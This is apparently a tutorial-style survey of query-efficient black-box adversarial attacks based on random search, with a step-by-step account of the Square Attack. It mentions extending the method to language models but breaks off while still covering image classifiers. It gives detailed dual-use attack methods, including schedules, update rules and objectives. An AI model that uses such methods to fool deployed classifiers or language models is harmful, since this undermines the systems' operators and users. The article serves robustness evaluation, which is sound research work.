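# Random search as a query-efficient black-box adversarial attack: from image classifiers to language models

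## Black-box attacks and random search: the basic notions

Random search is one of the simplest optimisation methods. It randomly changes the best input found so far, measures the result, and keeps the change only if the result improved. Since about 2019, researchers have used it for black-box adversarial attacks, which test how easily someone can fool a machine-learning model without seeing its inner workings. They measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs, where each query sends the model one input and reads back one output. The best-known attack based on random search, the Square Attack of 2019, recolours random squares in a picture until an image classifier gets the label wrong. In 2023 and 2024, researchers applied the same procedure to language models by randomly changing pieces of text.

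Image-recognition networks that do very well on ordinary photographs can fail after tiny, deliberately chosen changes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a standard network of the time, which may recognise a tiger cat perfectly but label the same picture a bus once someone slightly changes the pixel values in the right way. People often cannot see the difference.

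### Adversarial examples and the norm budget

An image is represented as a point x in [0,1]^d, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528. The classifier f maps x to K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

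Suppose f labels x correctly as class y. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, call a second point x̂ an adversarial example for x if

argmax_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y,  ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε,  and x̂ ∈ [0,1]^d.

An adversarial example is a valid image that the classifier labels incorrectly and that differs from the original by no more than a perturbation budget ε. The budget stands in for a human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing.

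The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Andriushchenko and colleagues set ε = 0.05 in l∞, about 13 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, and ε = 5 in l2. These budgets allow different changes, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its norm and ε. Shifting every value of a 224-pixel image by 0.05 stays within the l∞ budget but has an l2 length of about 19. The l2 budget allows 25 values to change from 0 to 1, which the l∞ budget forbids.

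### What the attacker can read

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each input value to raise or lower the loss, for all values at once. A score-based black-box attacker sees only the scores the model returns, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a query limit in both of these black-box settings. It also adds a transfer-based setting, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target.

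Gradients make white-box attacks efficient, but some defences make the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking). Score-based attacks offer a way around this because they use the model's output scores instead of its gradients. Brendel and colleagues argued that deployed systems rarely reveal these scores and that decision-based attacks matter more in practice. That objection is fair for an outsider attacking a commercial service, but much weaker for developers testing their own models, since they have access to the scores. Such testing fits the primary goal that Andriushchenko and colleagues name, which is to evaluate robustness efficiently.

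To use scores, an attacker has to boil them down to one number that falls as success gets nearer. The margin loss does this:

L(f(x̂), y) = f_y(x̂) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x̂),

the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Take a picture of a cat, a classifier with three classes, and three possible changes to the picture:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
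| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | cat |
| Change A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | cat |
| Change B | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 | cat |
| Change C | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.05 | dog |

The loss turns negative exactly when the label flips. Change A nearly flips it, but an attacker can see this only from the scores, because the label is "cat" for the original, for A and for B. The Boundary Attack, a decision-based method by Brendel and colleagues, therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, however distorted, and moves towards the original by random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong.

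Which change is better also depends on the objective. Change B lowers the cat score more than A does, but the whole decrease goes to the fox, which still trails the dog. The margin therefore stays wider than under A, so A is better under the margin loss. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), an attack that paints thin rectangles over a picture, minimises the probability of the original class and would rank B higher.

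The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular class t, so the natural objective is to raise the score of t. Targeted attacks are much harder. With about 1% of the picture covered and a limit of 5,000 queries, Gupta and colleagues fooled the network ResNet-50 on 90.0% of images in the untargeted setting and on 20.2% when they drew the target class at random.

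### Random search from 1960 onwards

The method comes from control engineering. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed it for systems with many adjustable parameters whose output someone wants to hold at its peak, and described a device that did the job. His theoretical analysis followed in 1963. (The general concept may be older: Schrack and Choit (1976), in *Optimized Relative Step Size Random Searches*, credit it to R. L. Anderson, who wrote in 1953 about finding the best operating conditions.)

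Each round of the search draws a random change δ from a proposal distribution, which determines how likely each change is, and queries the objective at x̂ + δ. If the value is better than the best so far, x̂ + δ becomes the new x̂; otherwise the search discards δ and draws again. In Rastrigin's version, δ has a fixed length and a direction drawn uniformly from the sphere. Matyas in 1965 drew δ from a normal distribution, so its length varies as well. Schumer and Steiglitz in 1968 made the step size grow or shrink according to the search's recent successes and failures.

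Random search uses only whether a candidate improves the objective, not by how much. Auger and Hansen (2013), in *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions*, point out that searches of this kind therefore take exactly the same steps if the objective is transformed by any strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm.

Random search is easily confused with drawing points at random. Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) call the second method pure random search. It draws every point independently from one fixed distribution, so earlier results don't affect where the next point falls.

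A toy example shows how many queries a search can save by building on earlier results. Suppose a panel has 20 on/off switches with one correct setting, and a meter displays how many switches are right. Independent random settings take 2²⁰ draws on average, a little over a million, to hit the correct one. A search that starts with every switch wrong, repeatedly flips one at random, and keeps the flip only if the meter goes up takes about 72 queries on average. If the meter lit up only for the complete solution, no flip before the last would register as an improvement, and the advantage would disappear. The search needs feedback on partial progress, which a score provides but a label alone does not.

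### The cost of an accepted step

Where does the 72 come from? Let q be the share of proposals that would improve the objective from the current point. A rejected proposal leaves the point where it was, so as long as the proposal distribution stays the same, each new draw has the same chance q. Write E for the expected number of queries up to and including the next accepted step. One query is certain; with probability 1 − q it fails and the wait starts afresh:

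E = 1 + (1 − q)E, and so E = 1/q.

An accepted step takes two queries on average when q = 0.5 and a hundred when q = 0.01. Under a limit of 10,000 queries per image, which is common in this literature, the first search makes about 5,000 improvements and the second about 100. On the switch panel, q starts at 1, because every flip helps, and falls to 1/20 when only one switch is still wrong. Fixing all the switches takes 20/20 + 20/19 + … + 20/1 ≈ 72 queries on average. Most of these come near the end, with the last switch alone taking 20.

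Progress per query depends on the success rate q multiplied by the gain per accepted step, so making q as large as possible does not give the fastest progress. Schrack and Choit worked this out for the textbook objective, the squared distance to the best point, with steps in uniformly random directions. As the step shrinks, q approaches one half, but the gain from each success approaches zero. In three dimensions, their formulas give a success rate of 49.5% for a step of 2% of the remaining distance, and the objective falls by about 1% per query. A step of two thirds of the distance succeeds only a third of the time but lowers the objective by about 15% per query. For the same objective in many dimensions, progress is fastest at a success rate of about 0.27, and the classical rule of thumb that Auger and Hansen analyse adjusts the step size to keep the rate near one in five.

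High dimensionality is the main obstacle to random search on images. According to Schrack and Choit, the best step size falls from 0.67 of the remaining distance in three dimensions to 0.12 in a hundred. Stich, Müller and Gärtner (2011), in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit*, analysed a search that picks a random direction and moves the best distance along it. On smooth convex functions, the guaranteed progress of one step is worse than that of a gradient step by a factor proportional to the number of dimensions. Neural networks are not convex, so the result does not transfer directly, but it is discouraging for images with 150,528 dimensions. The result also assumes that the search favours no direction over any other. An attacker who knows something about how the model processes its input can do better, and Brendel and colleagues had already found that the efficiency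 of their own attack depended crucially on the proposal distribution. The Square Attack needs few queries mainly because it uses a better proposal distribution.

### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands or more. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.9. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of this number, called the log-probability, which is −0.11 for a probability of 0.9, −4.6 for 0.01 and 0 for 1. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Using the logarithm doesn't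 change which candidates random search accepts, because the logarithm is strictly increasing. Next-token prediction is a kind of classification with the vocabulary as the list of classes, so the log-probability of one chosen token can serve as the objective, much as the score of class t does in a targeted attack on images. The norm budget is harder to carry over because a token can't change by a small amount such as 0.05, as a pixel can. A limit on a text attack instead has to specify which tokens may change and how many.

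### How researchers score an attack

The failure rate is the share of correctly classified inputs on which the attack finds no adversarial example within its query limit; the success rate is the remainder. Researchers also report the average and median number of queries. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of 29 query-based attacks, uses the same measures. The median is useful because waiting times are skewed. At q = 0.01 the average wait for an improvement is 100 queries, but half of all waits end by the 69th query, and a few images that need very many queries can greatly raise the average.

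Average query counts from different papers may not be comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues average over successful attacks only, while Gupta and colleagues include failures and count each one at the query limit. If an attack with a limit of 10,000 queries succeeds on 900 of 1,000 images and needs 100 queries on average when it succeeds, its average is 100 by the first convention and 1,090 by the second. Counting only successes can also flatter a weak attack, because its average leaves out the hard images on which it fails. Counting failures at the limit makes the average depend on the limit. In the targeted test on ResNet-50, the average of Gupta and colleagues rose from 4,551 to 8,183 when they doubled the limit from 5,000 to 10,000, even though the success rate improved from 20.2% to 31.8%.

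Robust accuracy describes the model rather than the attack. It is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The denominator includes inputs the model misclassified before the attack. If a model labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 722 of them, the attack's failure rate is 38 in 760, or 5%, and the robust accuracy is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%. This is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might fool it on some of the remaining 38.

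## Score-based image attacks before the Square Attack (2017-2019)

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers used an image classifier's scores to attack it in two ways. Some estimated the gradient from the scores and then ran an ordinary gradient attack with the estimate. Others searched directly for changes to the image that moved the score, without estimating a gradient. Both groups reduced the number of queries mostly by exploiting the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to affect a classifier in similar ways.

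### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

The textbook way to measure a slope without calculus is the finite difference. To find out how a score f responds to the i-th value of an image, raise that value slightly, query, lower it slightly, query again, and divide:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h,

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this formula with h = 0.0001. They also worked out why nobody should apply it naively. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, which makes 268,203 values. At two queries per value, a single gradient costs 536,406 queries, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. If a query takes 20 milliseconds, one step takes about three hours.

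ZOO therefore picks a value at random, estimates its slope with two queries and changes it immediately, without ever computing the full gradient. In practice, it handles 128 values at a time. For large images, it searches over a noise picture of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) and enlarges this to full size before adding it to the photograph. When progress stalls, it moves to a 64 × 64 noise picture and concentrates on the regions where earlier changes were largest. Chen and colleagues compare the logarithms of the class probabilities because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, which makes the raw differences hard to use.

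### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured slopes along random directions through the whole image. Their method is a version of natural evolution strategies (NES). To raise the probability P of a target class t, the attacker draws n vectors u_i of normally distributed noise, queries the image with each one added and subtracted, and computes

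ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ [P(t | x + σu_i) − P(t | x − σu_i)] u_i.

For a small σ, the bracket divided by 2σ is roughly the slope along u_i, so a direction gets a positive weight if it raises the probability and a negative weight if it lowers it. The expected value of ĝ is close to the true gradient, and averaging over many draws reduces the error. The attacker then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of ĝ, clips the result to the perturbation budget, and estimates the gradient again at the new image.

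Each gradient estimate is very poor. With n random directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d. Fifty directions, which take 100 queries, give a cosine of about 0.014 on Inception-v3, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues still made the classifier output a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05 in l∞, with a median of 11,550 queries. By their account, earlier targeted attacks needed millions.

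An attack can succeed even with a poor estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how much of the gradient an attack needs. They changed every value in an image by 0.05 in a single step, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and a random sign for the rest. More than 60% of the images changed label. An NES estimate from 100 queries gets far fewer signs right, but the attack takes many steps, over which the random errors partly cancel.

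The same paper also proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, and that least squares is the best available estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Attackers therefore needed some prior knowledge of the gradient to estimate it using fewer queries.

### Bandits: tiles and memory

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that gradients at consecutive steps of an attack are very similar, with a cosine of about 0.9. They also found that gradients are similar at neighbouring pixels, so replacing each square tile of the gradient by its average keeps the direction fairly similar. Tiles of k × k pixels cut the number of unknowns by a factor of k². With 10 × 10 tiles, 268,203 values shrink to about 2,700, and by the square-root rule above, the same number of queries can give an estimate up to ten times as accurate.

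Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action taken. It keeps a running guess v of the gradient, with one number per tile and colour. In each round, it makes two new guesses by adding a random vector to v and subtracting the same vector from v. It queries the classifier on the image shifted slightly along each guess, then moves v towards the guess that raised the classifier's loss more. It also moves the image a step along v and carries the updated v into the next round. A round needs only two queries, whereas NES queries a whole batch of directions before every step.

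On Inception-v3, with an l∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the guess from step to step reduced this to 11.6%, and adding tiles reduced it to 4.6%. The average number of queries over successful attacks went from 1,735 to 1,781 and then to 1,117. The slight rise to 1,781 occurs because each average covers only that attack's own successes. On the images that NES fooled, the averages were 1,735, 1,214 and 703.

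An attacker who estimates gradients still has to choose step sizes, learning rates and how far to nudge the image, and a bad choice wastes queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that gradient masking can defeat finite differences as well as white-box attacks. If a defence makes the scores almost flat around the original image, tiny nudges reveal very little.

### SimBA: try plus, then minus

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the gradient estimate. Their attack, SimBA, starts from a list of directions that all have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another (an orthonormal basis). In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack then repeats four steps until the label changes:

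1. Pick a direction q from the list at random and cross it off.
2. Add s·q to the current image, where s is a fixed step size, and query. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise subtract s·q from the current image instead, and query again. Keep this change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the image alone and return to step 1.

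This is random search that also tries the opposite step when the first one fails. If the score is nearly linear over such a small step, subtracting q helps the attack whenever adding it hurts. The first try works about half the time, so each direction should take about 1.5 queries on average, and Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5. On ResNet-50, at least one of the two signs lowered the probability for 73% of single-pixel directions, and neither did for the rest.

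The proportion was 98% for a different basis, the low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes a picture as a sum of smooth waves. Each of these directions changes the whole picture in a gentle pattern. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, the pixel version needed 1,665 queries on average and succeeded on 98.6%, while the DCT version needed 1,283 and succeeded on 97.8%. But the DCT version can get stuck on images that the pixel version can handle. This was clearer in targeted attacks, where a few such images gave it a higher average (8,824 queries against 7,899) despite a lower median (4,854 against 7,038).

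Guo and colleagues report 5,251 queries and a success rate of only 80.5% for Bandits in the same untargeted test. I would interpret this gap cautiously, because they ran Bandits with its default settings and gradient-estimation attacks depend heavily on tuning.

 

Because SimBA's directions are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the accepted steps add up, and after T steps of size s the perturbation has an l2 length of at most s√T. Guo and colleagues used s = 0.2. At that size, reaching a length of 5, the l2 budget that Andriushchenko and colleagues set for ImageNet, takes 625 accepted steps and roughly 900 queries or more. A larger s reaches that length in fewer steps but leaves a more visible change. The small step size was partly deliberate, because SimBA aims for small perturbations and does not try to fill a given budget.

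Andriushchenko and colleagues identify a second drawback. SimBA uses each direction only once, and no combination of the remaining directions can cancel a step already taken. A step that lowered the score early on may become useless or harmful after hundreds of other changes, but it stays in the image and adds to the perturbation's length.

A better list of directions might not have helped. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested a basis built from network gradients, which did about as well as a well-tuned DCT basis and sometimes slightly worse. The paper concludes that the DCT version already appears to perform as well as any single fixed orthonormal basis can.

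### Why successful l∞ changes sit at the corners

An l∞ budget limits each value separately, so the allowed images fill a box around the original. At each corner of the box, every value has moved by exactly +ε or −ε. Moon, An and Song (2019) argued in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* that an attacker needs to consider only the corners.

Their argument starts from the linear approximation of the classification loss ℓ, which rises as the classifier does worse:

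ℓ(x̂) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ (x̂_i − x_i) g_i,

where g is the gradient. Each term of the sum depends on one value only, and it is largest when that value moves as far as the budget allows in the direction of the sign of g_i. With g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.05, the best change is (+0.05, −0.05, +0.05), which raises the loss by 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.021. Even the third value, which hardly matters, should move the full distance.

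A neural network is not linear, so this does not prove that the best adversarial example lies at a corner. Moon and colleagues checked with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that repeatedly takes a gradient step and clips the result to the box. When PGD converged on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, most of the values in the perturbation were at +ε or −ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the main exceptions are pixels too close to black or white to change by the full ε.

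The attacker's problem now resembles the panel of on/off switches from the previous section, with one switch for each value in the image. The switches for an Inception-v3 image have 2^268,203 possible settings, and they interact, so the attacks of 2019 flipped them in groups.

### Searching the corners in blocks

Moon and colleagues' attack, Parsimonious, divides a 256 × 256 noise image into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, 64 per colour and 192 in all. Every block starts at −ε. The attack measures how much switching each block to +ε would raise the loss, makes the switches that raise it most, and then checks whether switching any of them back would raise it further. It then splits each block into four and repeats the procedure. Most attacks succeed before the blocks get very small.

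Measuring every block again after each switch would use too many queries. Parsimonious keeps the old measurements in a ranked list and repeats only the one at the top. If that block still beats the old figures for all the others, the attack switches it without checking them. This shortcut is exact when gains can only shrink as more blocks switch, a property known as submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that the loss does not always have it. In their two-value counterexample, switching the second value gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the first has switched. They rely on the property holding approximately, and the results suggest that it holds well enough. They compared three black-box attacks on 10,000 images with Inception-v3, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

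| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average on images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 603 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 376 |

This comparison is fairer to Bandits than the one with SimBA, because Moon and colleagues got up-to-date settings from the Bandits developers. Parsimonious has only one setting, the initial block size. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 48.0% of images even though the network was trained to resist attacks, slightly more than the 47.2% for a 20-step PGD attack with full access to the gradient.

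*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) also searches the corners of the box, because it estimates only the signs of the gradient, and a list of signs multiplied by ε is a corner. Its attack, SignHunter, starts with a random list of signs and flips all of them. It then flips the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, and undoes any flip that lowers the loss.

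One query can correct many signs at once. Under the linear approximation, flipping a chunk raises the loss if the wrong signs in it outweigh the right ones, with each sign weighted by the size of its gradient entry. If all n entries have the same size, and the initial guess is right throughout the first half and wrong throughout the second, SignHunter finds all the signs in three queries, while flipping them one at a time takes n + 1. The entries of real gradients differ in size, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that their sizes cluster together, so the signs within a chunk have fairly equal weight. If finite differences approximate the slope well, SignHunter provably does at least as well as a single white-box step along the gradient's signs, given about as many queries as a full gradient estimate would need. In practice it needs a small fraction of that number.

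Meunier and colleagues, in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019), combined the tiles used in Bandits with evolution strategies, which generate random candidates and use the better ones to guide the next draw. Their strongest version used CMA, which adapts the shape of its random distribution to the changes that have worked. A simpler version, the Cauchy (1+1) strategy, is random search with a proposal distribution that occasionally makes very large jumps. The paper also reported that a single perturbation made of random tiles, with no search at all, could fool a network, but left the explanation to future work.

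### Fixed blocks and unused budget

Parsimonious and the evolution strategies fix the positions of their blocks before the search begins, and the order of the values in SignHunter's list determines its chunks. Suppose a classifier is sensitive to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels centred on the point where four of Parsimonious's 32 × 32 blocks meet. Each block covers a quarter of the patch and lies three quarters outside it. The attack can match the patch only after splitting the blocks, and must then switch four of the smaller ones. A square that could be placed anywhere would match the patch in one move. On a 256 × 256 picture, a 32-pixel square has 225 × 225 = 50,625 possible positions, only 64 of which lie on the grid.

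These attacks differed in how soon they used the full perturbation budget. In l∞, an attack that moves from corner to corner uses the full ε from its first query, although Parsimonious first uses it to darken the whole image slightly. In l2, SimBA builds up its perturbation over hundreds of queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the corner methods are hard to adapt to l2, because all the pixels share one budget and a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. None of these attacks could place its changes freely and also use the full budget from the first query under both norms.

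## The Square Attack step by step (2019-2020)

Andriushchenko and colleagues released the Square Attack in December 2019 and published the final version in 2020. The attack can place a change anywhere in the picture, and it uses almost the whole perturbation budget from the first query under either the l∞ or the l2 norm. It uses ordinary random search, to which they added a starting pattern, a proposal distribution and a schedule for the size of the changes. The starting patterns and proposal distributions differ between the two norms.

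### The loop

The attack needs a picture x, its correct label y, a budget ε and a query limit N. It then runs as follows:

1. **Initialise.** Add a random pattern that already uses the budget to x, and call the result x̂. Query the classifier on x̂ and record the margin loss.
2. **Choose a size.** Read the side h of the next square from the schedule.
3. **Draw an update.** Draw a random change δ that affects only a square of h × h pixels (two such squares in l2).
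4. **Project.** Add δ to x̂, then clip the result so that it stays within the budget and every value lies between 0 and 1.
5. **Query.** Run the classifier on the result and compute its margin loss.
6. **Accept or reject.** If the loss is lower than the best so far, the result becomes the new x̂. Otherwise discard it.
7. **Stop or repeat.** Stop if the classifier now gives the wrong label or the queries have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

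Suppose a picture of a cat has a margin loss of 0.30, and the starting pattern lowers it to 0.12. The next three squares give 0.15, 0.07 and −0.02. The attack discards the first square, keeps the second, and stops after the third because the label has changed. It has used four queries, one for the pattern and one for each square. Nearly all the computing time is spent running the classifier, so the attack takes roughly as long as N ordinary predictions at most.

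The attack keeps the starting pattern even if it raises the loss. At this point, the pseudocode of Andriushchenko and colleagues records the loss of the original picture instead of the patterned one. An attack that followed it literally would compare the first square's loss with the original 0.30 and accept a result of 0.25, even though the pattern had already lowered the loss to 0.12. The open-source attack library torchattacks records the loss of the patterned picture, which is presumably the intended behavior.

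### Stripes and squares for l∞

The l∞ version starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each column of the picture, the attack draws a random sign for red, green and blue separately, and shifts that colour by +ε or −ε all the way down the column. A picture 224 pixels wide needs 224 × 3 = 672 random signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. (Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, slide small filters across the picture.)

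The stripes put the perturbation at a corner of the l∞ box from the start, and the squares then move it from corner to corner. To propose a square, the attack picks a position uniformly at random from those where the square fits inside the image. It then draws one sign for each colour channel and adds 2ε with that sign to the channel at every pixel in the square.

The step has to be 2ε because it must carry a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Take one value in one channel, with an original of 0.40 and a budget of 0.05. It may lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, and the stripes have put it at 0.45. An update of −0.10 takes it to 0.35. An update of +0.10 takes it to 0.55, which is outside the budget, so the projection clips it back to 0.45. The same thing happens in reverse if the value starts at 0.35:

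| Current value | Update | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A negative update gives 0.35 and a positive update gives 0.45, regardless of the previous value. Because the whole square shares one sign per channel, each channel ends up with a uniform offset across the square, replacing any stripes or earlier squares there.

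A uniform offset keeps the detail of the photograph and adds a slight tint. If two neighbouring pixels have original red values of 0.40 and 0.62, a negative sign for red changes them to 0.35 and 0.57. Three channels with two signs each give eight possible tints, which Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) describe in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* as the corners of a colour cube. The offset is smaller only where it would push a value below 0 or above 1. An original value of 0.02 can fall by at most 0.02, but it can still rise by 0.05.

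Since each square overwrites what it covers, the attack can undo an earlier choice that has become harmful, which SimBA could not.

Overwriting also wastes some queries. If a square lands in an area that already has a single tint, it has a one in eight chance of drawing the same tint again and leaving the picture unchanged. The loss then stays the same, and the attack rejects the square after using a query. Such repeats are more likely late in the search, when small squares often land inside larger, earlier ones. The code in torchattacks doesn't check for them before it queries the classifier.

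Every position is equally likely, but pixels near the centre are changed more often than pixels near the edges. A square of 50 × 50 pixels fits into a picture of 224 × 224 in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions. A pixel near the centre lies inside 2,500 of them, or about 8%, while a corner pixel lies inside only one. Large squares almost never reach the corners, so the corners keep their stripes until much later in the search, or even to the end.

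### How the squares shrink

The schedule specifies p, the fraction of the picture's pixels that a square covers. If the picture is w pixels wide and high, the side h is the whole number closest to

√(p·w²) = w√p.

For ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues start the l∞ attack at p = 0.05. With a limit of 10,000 queries, they halve p at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Halving the area divides the side by √2, so a 224-pixel picture gets these squares:

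| Up to iteration | Share of pixels (p) | Side h | Pixels in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 50 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 35 | 1,225 |
| 200 | 1.25% | 25 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 | 324 |
| 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 | 169 |
| 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 | 81 |
| 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 | 36 |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 | 9 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare shrinking the squares to reducing the step size in gradient methods. A large square can change the score a lot, but once the perturbation is fairly good, a large random overwrite will probably undo more progress than it makes. Smaller squares make finer corrections. The side halves to 25 pixels after 50 iterations, but takes another 950 to shrink to 13.

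The schedule is the same for every picture and does not depend on how many recent proposals succeeded. In this respect the Square Attack is simpler than Schumer and Steiglitz's adaptive search from 1968. The schedule's only free parameter is the starting value of p. Andriushchenko and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, so the first square is 18 pixels wide in a picture 32 pixels wide.

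For any other query limit, the attack stretches or compresses the schedule in proportion. Yatsura and colleagues write the halving points as percentages of the limit: 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80. The first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query attack therefore differ from a full 1,000-query attack. At query 150, the 10,000-query attack draws squares 25 pixels wide, while the 1,000-query attack is already down to 13.

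Different implementations use different schedules under the same name. According to Yatsura and colleagues, the version in AutoAttack, a later suite of attacks for testing defences, starts at p = 0.8 and allows 5,000 queries but keeps the halving points meant for 10,000, so the last two halvings never happen. torchattacks has the same default p and limit, but rescales the schedule and adds a ninth halving at iteration 500 (out of 10,000) that the Square Attack paper doesn't list. On a 224-pixel picture, its default squares shrink from 200 pixels to 9, compared with 50 to 3 in the original ImageNet settings. Comparisons of query counts for "the Square Attack" therefore need to account for which schedule was used.

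### Moving a fixed budget around in l2

Under l∞, the attack can change one square without reducing the perturbation elsewhere. Under l2, all the values share one budget, so once the perturbation reaches its maximum length, it can grow in one place only if it shrinks elsewhere. Shrinking the whole perturbation slightly would make room, but it would also alter every pixel, so the update would no longer be local.

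The l2 version solves this by drawing two windows of the same size at random positions. It sets the perturbation to zero in one and adds that window's share of the budget to the other. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe this as moving the perturbation's mass from one location to another.

What the attack adds to the strengthened window is not a flat tint. With a budget of 5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel picture, each value would change by only 0.013, or about 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Successful l2 perturbations usually look different, with large changes to some pixels and very small changes to many others. Andriushchenko and colleagues imitate this with a shape called η, which has two centres. They split the window into two halves, one positive and one negative, each with a sharp peak that falls away towards the edges. At a distance r from the peak (the larger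 of the horizontal and vertical distances), the size of the change is

1/(r+1)² + 1/(r+2)² + … + 1/(n+1)², where n is h/2 rounded down.

In a 9×9 window, this gives 1.46 at the peak, then 0.46, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04 at distances 1 to 4. The two peaks account for nearly half of the shape's squared length, although the window has 81 pixels. The attack places the halves side by side or one above the other, with equal probability. The halves have opposite signs, which creates a strong local contrast between them and reduced the number of queries in the paper's tests.

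Write ν = x̂ − x for the current perturbation, W₁ for the window to strengthen and W₂ for the one to empty. The update works on each of the c colour channels separately:

1. Scale the existing perturbation in W₁ to length 1. Scale η to length 1 as well, give it a random sign, and add the two together.
2. Work out the budget available for W₁ in this channel. Its square is ‖ν in W₁ and W₂‖² + (ε² − ‖ν‖²)/c.
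3. Set W₂ to zero, so that it shows the original photograph again.
4. Scale the pattern from the first step to the available length and write it into W₁.

The second step uses squared lengths because, unlike plain lengths, they add up across separate parts of a picture. The last term, ε² − ‖ν‖², is the unused budget, which the channels share equally. The first step weights the old content and the new shape equally, so an l2 update blends them, whereas an l∞ square replaces the old content.

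For a greyscale picture, which has only one channel, a budget of ε = 5 allows a perturbation with a squared length of up to ε² = 25. Suppose the current perturbation has a squared length of 24.7, with 1.2 in W₁, 0.5 in W₂ and 23.0 in the rest of the picture, which leaves 0.3 unused. The update sets the perturbation in W₂ to zero and raises the squared length in W₁ to 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0. The total is then 23.0 + 2.0 = 25, the full budget.

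To build the starting pattern, the attack divides the picture into a grid of 5 × 5 tiles, puts a copy of η in each one with random signs, and scales the result to length ε. The schedule is the same, except that it starts at p = 0.1 for ImageNet and keeps the window's side at 3 pixels or more, since η has two halves that must fit. On a 224-pixel picture, the first window has a side of 71 pixels.

### Proposition 1: the length stays at ε

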